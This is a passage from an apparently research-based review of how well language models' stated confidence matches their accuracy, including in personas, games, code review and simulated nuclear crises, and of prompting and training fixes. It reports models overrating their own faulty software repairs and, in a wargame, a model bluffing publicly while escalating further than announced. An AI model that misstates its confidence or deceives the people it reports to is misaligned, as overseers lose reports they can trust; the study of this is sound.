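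People hedge for social reasons as well as to express uncertainty, so a model playing a role can't always be both realistic and clear about its confidence, even if it is better calibrated. A model playing an adviser that always matched its hedges to its internal confidence would give a colleague and the President the same warning in the same words. This would be clearer to a user who needs a forecast, but less like a real adviser.

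### Experts, lay people and models without a role

Only RadLE 2.0 compared models with experts. The persuasion experiment used members of the public, and the Carnegie Mellon tasks required no professional training. Neither LifeEval nor the test by Liu and Cohan had human participants, and Tao and colleagues used people only to interpret hedges. These studies therefore provide little evidence of how a simulated defence adviser would compare with a real one.

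The comparisons show that people are not generally better than models at judging how confident to be. Lay people did correct their estimates after performing poorly, which older chatbots often failed to do, and radiologists were probably better than many current models at abstaining on difficult cases. None of the comparisons shows that people respond better to difficulty than models do, or that their hedges convey probability more accurately.

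Most of the models were also given no role. Even in the persuasion experiment, the prompt described a task and a writing style, not a kind of person. A role could change the result in either direction. A model told to play a careful radiologist might answer "I don't know" more often and gain points on RadLE 2.0. But Xu and colleagues found that models predict higher scores for an expert even when playing one doesn't improve their accuracy. If these higher predictions also came with higher confidence in each diagnosis, a model playing a radiologist would lose more points for each mistake than the same model with no role.

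## Whether an agent's stated confidence matches what it then does

Overconfidence can do more damage in an agent than in a model answering a quiz, where it affects only one answer, because the agent acts on its judgments and may lose a game, approve faulty software or start a war in a simulation.

An agent's actions can fail to follow from its stated confidence, whether or not that confidence is accurate. In the earlier Taiwan example, holding fire was the better choice whenever the vessels had more than a 60% chance of backing off. A simulated adviser that puts the chance at 90% and opens fire acts against its stated belief, while one that holds fire acts consistently with it, even if 90% is far too high.

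### Chess with a hidden royal piece

In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) used a chess variant to check an agent's beliefs at the moment it acts. A player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece, which starts as the king. From the fourth turn, each player can secretly pass royal status to another piece, and can do so again 15 moves later. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for which opposing piece was royal. The software recorded the true answer, so Joshi could score the probabilities after the game.

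The main model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, played 80 games against a fixed program. In 62 cases it captured a piece that it had rated at least 50% likely to be royal. A calibrated model would have been right in about 31 or more of these cases, but Gemini was right in one. The correct case was among the 40 from a second set of games, after 22 cases with no successes.

Captures are not a random sample of a model's beliefs, which may explain part of this result. A player can only capture a piece that the opponent has left exposed, and Joshi notes that an exposed piece is less likely to be the royal one. Suppose a model rates a piece 60% likely to be royal on 100 occasions and is right on 60 of them, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the piece is exposed 5% of the time when it is royal and 50% of the time when it isn't, the model gets 3 chances to capture a royal piece and 20 to capture an ordinary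 one. If it takes them all, the share of correct captures is

$$P(\text{royal}\mid\text{exposed})=\frac{0.6\times 0.05}{0.6\times 0.05+0.4\times 0.5}\approx 0.13.$$

The model is perfectly calibrated on average, but its confidence is 47 points too high when it acts. It has access to the board, so it should have lowered its estimate for an exposed piece.

A model's own errors have a similar effect. If it goes after the piece it rates highest, it will choose an overrated piece more often than an underrated one, even if its errors average out to zero across all the pieces. A company that lets an agent act alone above some confidence threshold has the same problem, because the threshold also selects cases where the agent is overconfident.

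Gemini's probabilities were also poor on ordinary turns, so selection can't be the whole explanation. Once royal status could have moved, their Brier score was worse than if Gemini had given all the opponent's pieces equal probabilities. Joshi argues that the failure is still specific to acting, since high-confidence captures accounted for about 99% of the excess Brier score at the moment of capture. But the Brier score would produce much of this concentration anyway, because it squares each error: a wrong belief held at 80% adds 0.64, while one held at 10% adds only 0.01.

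The task may also have been close to impossible. No predictor that Joshi tried, including a purpose-built tracker with access to the game's internal state, did reliably better than assigning equal probabilities. This was mainly because the opposing program moved its royal status at nearly random times. Gemini could hardly have been right often, but it could have reported low confidence.

Other models did better, though on very few captures. GPT-5-mini was right in 2 of 14 high-confidence captures. Gemini 3 Flash was right in 7 of 24, and in 4 of 10 with a larger output limit. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right in 4 of 8, which is too few to show whether it was overconfident, since its true rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 79%. Joshi also cites a benchmark of 15 models in which Flash-Lite had the worst calibration, so Flash-Lite's 1 in 62 is probably closer to a worst case than to a typical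 model's result.

It is also unclear how far Gemini's beliefs influenced its captures. On turns when it named at least two candidates for the royal piece, 73.6% of its captures were of pieces it hadn't named, about what chance would produce. In one game, it gave two pieces a 70% and a 20% chance of being royal, captured a third for ordinary tactical reasons, and won because that piece happened to be royal. Someone who saw only the result would have concluded that the model had played well.

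### Beliefs and moves in card and dice games

In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) scored both the belief and the action at every decision. Three modest-sized open models (a Qwen, a Mistral and an OLMo) played five small games, including two simplified forms of poker and a one-die version of Liar's Dice. For each game, an algorithm calculated a strategy very close to an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If the opponent plays this way, its past moves imply a definite probability for each card it might hold.

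Kuhn poker, the simplest of the games, shows how the two scores work. Each player pays one chip into the pot and receives one card from a pack containing only a jack, a queen and a king. Say the model holds the queen and the opponent bets another chip. At equilibrium, an opponent in this position bets three times as often with the king as with the jack, so the correct belief is 25% jack and 75% king. If the model says 50% for each, its distance from the correct belief is

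$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(|0.50-0.25|+|0.50-0.75|\bigr)=0.25.$$

This measure, the total variation distance, is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common.

Matching the bet risks one chip to win three if the opponent holds the jack. At the model's stated 50% chance of a jack, matching is worth an average of $0.5\times 3-0.5\times 1=1$ chip more than folding. Folding would therefore contradict the model's stated belief, while matching would be consistent with it, even though the belief itself is wrong.

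The models' stated beliefs were on average 0.250 to 0.288 away from the equilibrium beliefs, about as far as in this example. Their actions agreed with their stated beliefs only a little more often than chance. Depending on the model, 39.0% to 52.8% of actions were a best response to the stated belief, compared with about 36% to 38% for random choices. In cases where the model's action changed with the state of the game, agreement was 19 percentage points above chance for Qwen and 17 for Mistral, but 4 points below chance for OLMo.

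Some of the models hardly used the information. Kingston and colleagues examined 38 combinations of model, game and opponent in which the equilibrium strategy called for different actions in different situations. In 10 of them, the model took the same action every time.

The researchers asked for the belief in a separate call after the action. That call described the opponent differently and didn't show the model what it had done, so a mismatch could mean that the model acted on a belief it never stated. Joshi avoided this by asking for the belief and the move in one reply, but then each may influence the other. The card and dice results also come from small models, which could be less consistent than leading ones. Still, Joshi cites work by Pal and colleagues that found models contradicting their earlier confidence in quite different settings, such as bets on prediction markets.

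### Two debaters who both expect to win

It is often hard to say who won a debate, since there is no correct answer to check afterwards. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win*, measured overconfidence without deciding who won. They ran 60 debates on public policy between ten models of the time, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. After each of its three speeches, a model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100.

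Exactly one debater can win. Let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the two ratings as probabilities, and let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. Since $a_A+a_B=1$, the average overconfidence of the pair is

$$\frac{(q_A-a_A)+(q_B-a_B)}{2}=\frac{q_A+q_B-1}{2}.$$

The formula gives the same average overconfidence whoever wins the debate. If debaters A and B say 80% and 75%, the average is 27.5 points. If A wins, A's rating was 20 points too low and B's was 75 points too high. If B wins, A's was 80 points too high and B's was 25 points too low.

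But a single debate can't show that either debater is badly calibrated. A calibrated debater might say 70% after a strong speech and 30% after a weak one. If both give strong speeches and neither has heard the other's, their ratings will add up to 140%. Over many debates, strong and weak speeches balance out, so for calibrated debaters the average total has to be 100%.

In 61.7% of the debates, both models finished by rating their own chance of winning at 75% or higher. Prasad and Nguyen call this a logical impossibility, which is too strong for any one debate, because each model gave its rating before seeing its opponent's latest speech. The averages are much harder to explain. The mean rating rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the closing ones, so the total for a typical pair rose from about 146% to 167%, whereas well-calibrated ratings would total about 100% on average.

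Underestimating a rival doesn't fully explain the models' overconfidence. When they debated copies of themselves and knew that the opponent was equally capable, their average estimate of their chance of winning still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the prompt said that this chance was exactly 50%, the average began at 50.0% and rose to 57.1%. The most effective remedy was telling the models to consider how the opponent could win as well as how they could. This cut the rise to about 3 percentage points, but the estimates began at 67%, so most of the overconfidence remained.

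People overrate their chances too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which American college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average. But the debaters' estimates had a standard deviation of 35 points, compared with 8 for the models' opening ratings. A simulated group of debaters would therefore be somewhat too confident on average, and their confidence would vary far too little.

A private rating may still reflect the role, since the model has just spent several speeches arguing for an assigned side. Human advocates may also come to believe their own case. If the same model read the transcript as a neutral observer, its estimate would show how much of the excess confidence came from being a debater.

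### Agents that predict their own success

Confidence matters more in practice when companies use it to decide whether to accept an agent's work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 software repairs from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. A separate agent running on the same model then read each repair and estimated the chance that it worked. In a second version of the review, the researchers told this agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

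| Model | Repairs that worked | Average estimate, ordinary review | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

With ordinary review, all three models greatly overestimated their success, and their estimates barely distinguished good repairs from bad ones. Ownership bias is unlikely to be the main cause, because the reviewing agent saw the repair as somebody else's work, and the models were also overconfident about repairs by other companies' models. GPT rated its own repairs 23 points higher than other models' repairs, but Gemini rated GPT's repairs higher than its own.

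The bug-finding prompt reduced expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line repair that later failed an 85% chance of working because it looked sensible. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and gave the repair a 25% chance.

But the prompt didn't help every model in this way. GPT lowered its estimates by 11 points for repairs that worked and 12 points for those that didn't. The prompt acted like a more doubtful persona, changing GPT's confidence without improving its judgement. A standard statistical correction to the ordinary estimates did much better, with a calibration error of 0.01. Claude and Gemini lowered their estimates more for repairs that didn't work than for those that did, as a useful critic should, but with only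 100 tasks the difference could be chance.

Suppose a company accepts every repair with an estimate of at least 70%. It would let through 72% of the faulty repairs under ordinary review and 45% under bug-finding review. That is a large improvement, but few companies would be happy with a check that misses nearly half the failures. Bug-finding review also cost about twice as much, at $0.52 per repair instead of $0.23.

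More information didn't reliably make the estimates more useful. In all three models, estimates made before any work began separated successes from failures slightly better than those made in an ordinary review of the finished repair, though the differences were within sampling error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair raises the reviewer's confidence. For one task, the estimate rose from 45% before work began, when the agent cited not knowing an exact setting as a concern, to 82% after it saw a repair that turned out to be wrong.

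The agents became more doubtful as they assessed work in progress. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% when a quarter of the work was done to 17% at three quarters, which was closer to the true success rate of 27% but ten points below it. But the estimates fell by similar amounts for successful and failed attempts, so an operator couldn't have used them to decide which attempts to stop. These models are no longer current, and training agents to predict failure may work better than prompting them.

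### Leaders who forecast before they act

Unlike software agents, which have no character to play, Payne's simulated nuclear leaders had a biography, a temperament and an intelligence assessment of their rival. They rated their confidence in each forecast of the opponent's next move as high, medium or low. Payne reports each model's overall forecast accuracy but not its accuracy at each confidence level, so the published results can't show whether the leaders were right more often when they claimed high confidence.

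Payne gave every action a number, from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for strategic nuclear war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts were within 50 points of the opponent's action 66% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 and 51% for Gemini 3 Flash. This margin is very wide for conventional conflict. A forecast of limited border incursions (50) would count as correct if the opponent sent all its forces home (0) or began an all-out conventional war (100). Most of the nuclear options are at least 100 points apart, so a nuclear forecast usually had to be exact.

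Average accuracy also hides the errors that decided games. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline but became much more aggressive as a deadline approached, and opponents who had learned to expect restraint did not anticipate the change. In one game, Gemini concluded that its rival's nuclear warnings were a bluff. GPT-5.2 then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, and the simulation's rule for random accidents turned them into all-out nuclear war. Claude's forecasts were at least 200 points too low 6% of the time, Gemini's 8% and GPT-5.2's 11%.

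The briefings roughly indicate how sure the characters should have been. President Alpha's intelligence on the rival was only moderately reliable, had significant gaps, and described the rival's leader as hard to predict. A President who usually claimed high confidence would be overconfident given what the character knew, even if the forecasts happened to come true. Counting each leader's confidence labels would be a simple way to check this.

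The models playing leaders in Payne's simulation sometimes expressed doubt without becoming more cautious. Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks" of escalation, and on the same turn threatened a strategic nuclear attack. The doubt and the threat may be consistent, because a leader can recognise a risk and still think it worth taking. Payne made each model explain how its action related to its forecast, but a fluent model can probably justify almost any action. To test consistency properly, researchers would need to know how much each leader valued the possible outcomes, which they do know in poker.

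The game allowed leaders to bluff in their public announcements. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation. At the middle levels, where tactical nuclear weapons came into play, they matched only 27% of the time, and Claude usually did more than it had announced. Someone who judged the character's honesty from the low-escalation turns would have been badly misled later. The private forecasts are a better guide to what the model expected, because it had no opponent to deceive in them.

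The assigned character seems to have mattered less than the model playing it. Each model played both the cautious President and the unpredictable Premier, and Payne reports that it kept its distinctive style of play in both roles. Similarly, pacifist and sociopathic players in the Taiwan wargame made much the same choices.

Kingston and colleagues cite a more direct test by Gao and colleagues (2026), in which models played Werewolf, a party game of secret roles and accusations. The agents received explicit beliefs about the other players, and their action exactly matched the top-ranked target about 21% of the time. Gao and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on how much the agents used the beliefs. Because the researchers supplied the beliefs, the test can't show whether agents act on their own beliefs. A simulated person also shouldn't always act on its stated beliefs, because real people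 sometimes don't. To judge how much inconsistency is realistic, researchers would have to ask human players for their beliefs in the same games.

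## Asking for confidence in better ways

Models' confidence figures may be poor partly because of how researchers ask for them. On this view, a model already has a usable estimate of its own uncertainty, and a better prompt can elicit it without retraining. Tao and colleagues' results partly support this view, since simply telling models to hedge when uncertain made most models' wording far more informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) also describes research suggesting that a model computes its confidence while it generates an answer, stores it, and retrieves it when asked. The stored value explained some of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities didn't, though the stored estimate can still be inaccurate.

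Models also can't report every internal quantity on request. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told three small open models to make their stated confidence reflect the probabilities behind their answers. The instruction didn't significantly change the models' average confidence or its correlation with those probabilities.

A prompt can improve calibration without bringing out any knowledge. If a model is too sure of everything, any prompt that lowers its numbers will reduce its ECE. Discrimination would be better evidence of a usable estimate, because a good prompt should lower confidence more for wrong answers than for right ones.

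### Several guesses, each with a probability

The oldest of these methods has the model consider alternatives before judging, a technique that reduces overconfidence in people. Tian and colleagues asked each model for its two or four best guesses and the probability that each was correct. They took the guess the model rated most likely as its answer and that guess's probability as its confidence. The method needs only one call and a few more words of output.

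Listing alternatives should lower confidence because the probabilities cannot total more than 100%. If a simulated adviser gives 25% to an attack by the militia vessels and 15% to a long standoff, at most 60% is left for a withdrawal. An adviser who rates only the withdrawal could give it a higher probability.

For GPT-4, the calibration errors were:

| Questions | One guess | Two guesses | Four guesses |
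|---|---|---|---|
| Science exams | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.056 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.350 | 0.315 | 0.198 |
| Trivia | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.041 |

Tian and colleagues say their version of ECE averages squared gaps, so these figures aren't comparable with those from other studies. Extra guesses helped on the two sets where GPT-4 was badly calibrated, but not on trivia, where it was already well calibrated.

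The extra guesses did little to improve discrimination. Tian and colleagues also measured how accurate a model would be if it answered only the questions it was surest of, averaged over all possible cut-offs. With four guesses instead of one, GPT-4's score fell from 0.843 to 0.815 on science and from 0.622 to 0.619 on misconceptions. In this test, the prompt mostly made GPT-4 less confident in all its answers. Xiong and colleagues got a better result with GPT-3.5, whose average AUROC was 0.65 with several guesses and 0.56 when it reasoned step by step to a single answer.

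No known study has tried this prompt on a model in role. The nearest evidence is that Prasad and Nguyen's debaters remained overconfident after being told to consider how their opponent could win. If the prompt worked in role, it could make the character less realistic, because an overconfident official may never have considered the alternatives it requires.

### Agreement across repeated runs

Repeated sampling avoids asking for a number at all, since the share of runs that agree serves as the confidence. Xiong and colleagues tried it with five runs of GPT-3.5, each of which reasoned step by step. They compared the result with the confidence that the model stated in a single run:

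| Questions | AUROC, stated | AUROC, five runs | ECE, stated | ECE, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Professional law | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Average of five sets | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

This is the best evidence so far that a model's output contains information about its errors that its stated confidence leaves out. The gain is greatest in arithmetic, where a calculation can go wrong in many ways and the same mistake rarely recurs across runs. In law, a model that has learned the wrong rule can apply it every time. The compute required grows in proportion to the number of runs, but Xiong and colleagues found that the benefit levelled off as they increased the number to 13.

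A variation uses the stated confidence as well. If run $i$ gives answer $\hat Y_i$ with stated confidence $C_i$, the combined confidence in an answer $\tilde Y$ is

$$C=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[\hat Y_i=\tilde Y]\,C_i}{\sum_i C_i}.$$

When every run gives the same answer, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, so the result is 100% even if the stated confidence was only 60% in each run. This may explain a poor result from Xu and colleagues, who used the formula with three runs. GPT-4o got 29% of the expert chemistry questions right, with an ECE of 0.57. They report using a temperature of zero, and if that applied to these runs too, the answers would hardly have varied.

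When a model plays a role, agreement across runs measures how stable the persona's answer is. If a model playing a medieval astronomer says in all 20 runs that the Sun goes round the Earth, the 100% agreement may accurately describe how settled the astronomer's opinion is, but it doesn't show how likely the claim is to be true. A more vivid persona could raise agreement without making any answer more accurate. The same happens when researchers make simulated respondents more consistent, as Bang and colleagues did by sharpening answer probabilities. A researcher who wants to measure the model's own uncertainty should therefore sample without the persona, though a misconception repeated across runs will still look like certainty.

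### Asking before the model answers

In Xu and colleagues' method, answer-free confidence estimation, the model estimates its confidence before it answers. The first prompt contains ten questions, and the model estimates how many it can answer correctly, giving only a number from 0 to 10. It then answers the ten questions in response to a separate prompt, using option letters only. An estimate of 6 counts as 60% confidence. The method adds one short call for every ten questions, so it uses much less compute than repeated sampling.

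To find out whether the order matters, Xu and colleagues also used a quiz prompt, in which the model answered the ten questions first and then estimated its score in the same reply. Averaged over physics, chemistry and biology, the ECE figures were:

| Model and prompt | High school | College | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, confidence with each answer | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o, quiz | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
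| GPT-4o, answer-free | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, confidence with each answer | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, quiz | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, answer-free | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 70B, confidence with each answer | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3 70B, quiz | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3 70B, answer-free | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The improvement is largest on the expert questions, and the quiz prompt produced little of it, so grouping the questions can't be the main cause. Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer interferes with judging confidence. Ownership bias could also explain the improvement, since a model that hasn't answered yet has no answer of its own to overrate. The remedy that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, presenting a finished answer as the user's, may work for the same reason.

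The paper's individual results show that the method cut average error by about 43% for GPT-4o and 58.4% for Claude. The paper mistakenly attributes the 58.4% reduction to GPT-4o.

On easy questions the method could make calibration worse. Llama got 90% of the college biology questions right with either prompt, but its ECE rose from 0.01 to 0.17. If the new prompt mainly lowers confidence across the board, we should expect calibration to improve on hard questions and worsen on easy ones. A simple comparison suggests that much of the gain comes from this general lowering. If all of a model's answers were given the same confidence, set to the median of its accuracies on the nine sets of questions, the average ECE would be 0.159 for GPT-4o, 0.153 for Claude and 0.145 for Llama. The answer-free estimates scored 0.132, 0.138 and 0.145, respectively. The comparison is unfavorable to the method,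 because the fixed percentage relies on knowing the accuracies in advance, and small batches add noise that inflates ECE. Still, a method that brought out a good sense of which questions are difficult should beat a fixed percentage by more than this.

GPT-4o shows the clearest sign of such a sense. On 100 questions from SimpleQA, its average confidence was 87% when it gave its confidence along with its answer, and 25% when it estimated its confidence first. Its accuracy was 31% and 36% respectively. The paper gives an ECE of 0.06 for the second condition, which must be a mistake, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and that gap was 11 points. Even so, 11 points is much smaller than the 56-point gap in the first condition.

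Xu and colleagues also compared the models with people, using results Moore and Healy published in 2008. GPT-4o's estimates followed difficulty more closely with the answer-free prompt than with the other prompts, but still less closely than people's did. The original human questions weren't available, so the people and the models took different quizzes, which may explain part of the difference.

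More fundamentally, the method gives all ten answers the same confidence, so an estimate of 6 out of 10 can't show which four to distrust. The method also needs a batch of similar questions, but a simulated adviser may have only one crisis to forecast.

When a model playing a role is asked for its confidence without any answers to judge, stereotypes probably affect its estimate more than they would with an ordinary confidence question, because it has only the questions and the persona to go on. Xu and colleagues used this method in their persona experiments, where Llama and Claude gave estimates that were too low in every demographic role. The same question asked outside the role would at least be about the model rather than the persona.

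### Practice rounds with a score

People can improve their calibration by making many predictions and seeing how they score. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a model a written version of this experience. The model first plays 50 rounds of a game, each with a four-option question about a common misconception. It answers with a confidence $c$ between 25% and 99%, and receives

$$s_{\text{right}}(c)=30\log_2(4c)\quad\text{or}\quad s_{\text{wrong}}(c)=30\log_2\frac{4(1-c)}{3}.$$

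An answer given at 25% confidence scores zero whether it is right or wrong. At 90%, a right answer earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, a right answer earns 60 and a wrong one loses 187, so the extra confidence adds little to the possible gain but more than doubles the possible loss. This rule is proper, like the Brier score.

A program then writes the record round by round, with the answer, the confidence, the score, the running averages and a verdict such as "You are currently overconfident." The model reads this record before every new question, along with an instruction to learn from it and think step by step.

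Fang and colleagues tested the two ingredients separately on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B, gpt-oss-20B and o3-mini, with questions on academic subjects, trivia and grade-school mathematics. The averages were:

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| With the game record | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 |
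| With both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 |

Reasoning alone accounts for about four fifths of the fall in ECE, largely by making the answers more accurate. Gemma's accuracy in mathematics rose from 30% to 95%, so its high confidence became justified. Adding the record to the reasoning lowered ECE a little further but slightly lowered AUROC. The record seems to help a model correct its general overconfidence but not identify which answers are doubtful.

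o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, had little room to improve. The full method reduced its ECE from 0.101 to 0.087 but lowered its AUROC from 0.720 to 0.684. A record can also worsen calibration that is already good. On mathematics, the game record alone raised gpt-oss-20B's ECE from an almost perfect 0.011 to 0.049.

One comparison hints at how the record works. Fang and colleagues tried a second scoring rule, which adds $c-\tfrac14$ for a right answer and subtracts the same amount for a wrong one. They call this rule strictly proper too, but it has the same flaw as the distance penalty $|q-a|$. Its expected score is linear in the stated confidence, so anyone more than 50% sure should claim the maximum. A model trying to maximize its score would have learned to exaggerate its confidence. Yet the average ECE was only 0.011 higher than with the proper rule, which is within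 the variation between runs. The models were probably responding to the plain verdict about overconfidence and hardly at all to the scoring incentives.

Ten rounds worked about as well as 50, but 100 rounds made Llama's calibration worse on academic questions. The full method takes three to four times as much computing as a direct question, mostly because of the longer prompts and the reasoning. It doesn't need correct answers from the task itself, though the game needs 50 questions with known answers.

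Fang and colleagues did not test personas. If the record describes the model's own mistakes, the obvious place to use it is in the model's own forecasts, outside the role. Inside the role, it would become part of the character's history. A simulated NATO official who has just read that his 90% forecasts come true 57% of the time knows something the real officials presumably didn't, and should become more cautious than they were.

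### Whether a character follows the request

All these methods except repeated sampling require the model to follow an instruction about confidence, and a persona can interfere with that. Ji and colleagues found that personas lowered strict instruction-following by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight of their models. They didn't test requests for confidence, but a model in character might reply "I'd stake my career on it" instead of giving a probability. How researchers score such replies can decide the result. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) counts any reply that lacks a valid answer or a valid confidence as a wrong answer at maximum confidence. Under that rule, a persona could look very overconfident only because it ignored the format.

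The persona may also change the stated confidence. The study of linguistic and internal confidence found that cues about attitude in the prompt consistently raised stated confidence, and many character descriptions are full of such cues. The wording of the request matters too. *Calibration Is Not Enough* gave stated confidence a robustness score of 0.986 when the researchers reworded the request for an answer, but 0.913 when they reworded the request for confidence. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) audited published comparisons of stated and probability-based confidence, and marked some as not fully specifying how the researchers obtained the confidence. If a new method beats an old one by a few points, the difference may come from the wording.

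One of the prompts in *MetaFaith* (2025) uses a role to elicit the model's confidence. The model is told to define the persona best suited to expressing uncertainty naturally and faithfully, and then to answer as that person. This could suit a user who doesn't mind who is speaking, but it doesn't help someone simulating a particular minister, because the minister can't be replaced with a more careful one.

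### Asking once in character and once outside it

A user who wants both the character's confidence and the model's could ask for each in turn. No known study has tested this with a probability for every answer. Xu and colleagues collected confidence estimates with and without demographic personas, but only for batches of ten questions, and they had no estimates from the people the personas described. Sturgeon and colleagues used a related method to study belief. After a model made a false claim, they asked a follow-up question whose answer should depend on whether the model believed the claim, and classified the reply as consistent with belief, inconsistent, hedged or incoherent. This method could show that a model made a claim in character without believing it, but it doesn't measure how sure the model is.

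The experiment below is a proposal. It would use several hundred forecasting questions whose outcomes became known only after the model's training ended, and on which real defence officials had already given probabilities. For each question, the researchers would collect four estimates from the model:

1. The model plays an official and gives the official's probability.
2. In a fresh session with no persona, the model gives its own probability.
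3. In the first session, after the official's reply, the researcher tells the model to drop the role and give its own probability.
4. In another fresh session with no persona, the model predicts what probability such an official would give.

The fresh sessions are necessary because a model may try to stay consistent with what it just wrote, as GPT-4o seems to have done in Han and colleagues' test of Shakespeare's knowledge. Comparing the second and third estimates would show whether having played the official changes the model's own forecast. The fourth would show whether acting the part adds anything beyond describing it.

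The researchers would also have to check that the model entered and left the role. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses a suitable scale, on which 3 means the model is fully playing the role and 0 or 1 means it identifies as an AI and shows no trace of the role. For the third estimate, the researchers should ask about the event rather than ask the model to rate its previous answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows a model "an answer you previously provided" and has it choose one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Using that wording in the role experiment would risk ownership bias and tie the model's estimate to the official's.

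For question $i$, let $r_i$ be the probability in role, $m_i$ the model's own probability from a fresh session, $h_i$ the average probability from real officials, and $a_i$ the outcome. Asking twice is worthwhile if both of these hold:

$$\sum_i (r_i-h_i)^2 < \sum_i (m_i-h_i)^2,\qquad \sum_i (m_i-a_i)^2 < \sum_i (r_i-a_i)^2.$$

The first means that the role brings the model closer to the officials, and the second that the model's own estimate is the better forecast. If $r_i$ and $m_i$ are nearly equal throughout, the persona has had no effect on confidence. If $r_i$ is always about 15 points above $m_i$, the model may be adding a fixed amount to its own estimate to sound confident, without considering what an official would know. Running the first step with many officials would also show whether the simulated probabilities vary as widely as the real ones.

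Two controls would guard against false positives. The researchers should repeat the second step with different wording, because the gap between $r_i$ and $m_i$ is informative only if it exceeds the effect of rewording. They should also try a persona unrelated to the subject, such as a pastry chef. If the difference between the two squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions, 400 questions give a standard error of $0.3/\sqrt{400}=0.015$. The experiment could then detect a difference in Brier score of about 0.03, but not a much smaller one.

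Even if both conditions held, the model's own probability could be badly overconfident, because leaving the role only returns the model to its usual behaviour as an assistant. An analyst would then have to improve that second answer another way, such as by sampling it several times.

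## Training models to report their confidence honestly

Most prompts that improve calibration do so by lowering confidence across the board. Some researchers conclude that models have to be trained to report confidence honestly, meaning that their stated confidence equals their actual chance of being right. In their view, models state inaccurate confidence levels because ordinary training never scores them, and scoring them would make them more accurate. For role-play, it also matters whether a habit learned on ordinary questions would persist when the model plays somebody else.

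The usual reward for reasoning models, $z$, is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $c$, the expected reward is

$$p\times 1+(1-p)\times 0=p.$$

A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one doesn't depend on the stated confidence $c$. A model that is right one time in five earns 0.2 on average whether it writes 20% or 99%, so training on this reward doesn't favour the honest number.

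### A reward that depends on the stated confidence

The method of Damani and colleagues, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

$$R=z-(c-z)^2.$$

A right answer earns $1-(1-c)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-c^2$. The average is

$$p\bigl[1-(1-c)^2\bigr]-(1-p)c^2=2pc-c^2=p^2-(c-p)^2.$$

The model therefore gets its highest average score, $p^2$, by reporting $c=p$. If it has a 20% chance of being right, it scores 0.04 on average when it honestly reports 20%, and $0.04-0.49=-0.45$ when it reports 90%.

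This reward gives the model no incentive to give deliberately wrong answers with 0% confidence, even though such answers are perfectly calibrated. They score 0, while an honest attempt with probability $p$ of being right scores $p^2$ on average, which is never less. The reward also favours the answer most likely to be right. With honestly reported confidence, an answer with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.36 on average, compared with 0.16 for one with a 40% chance.

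Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so that some questions were much harder to answer. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and on six other sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense:

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
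|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

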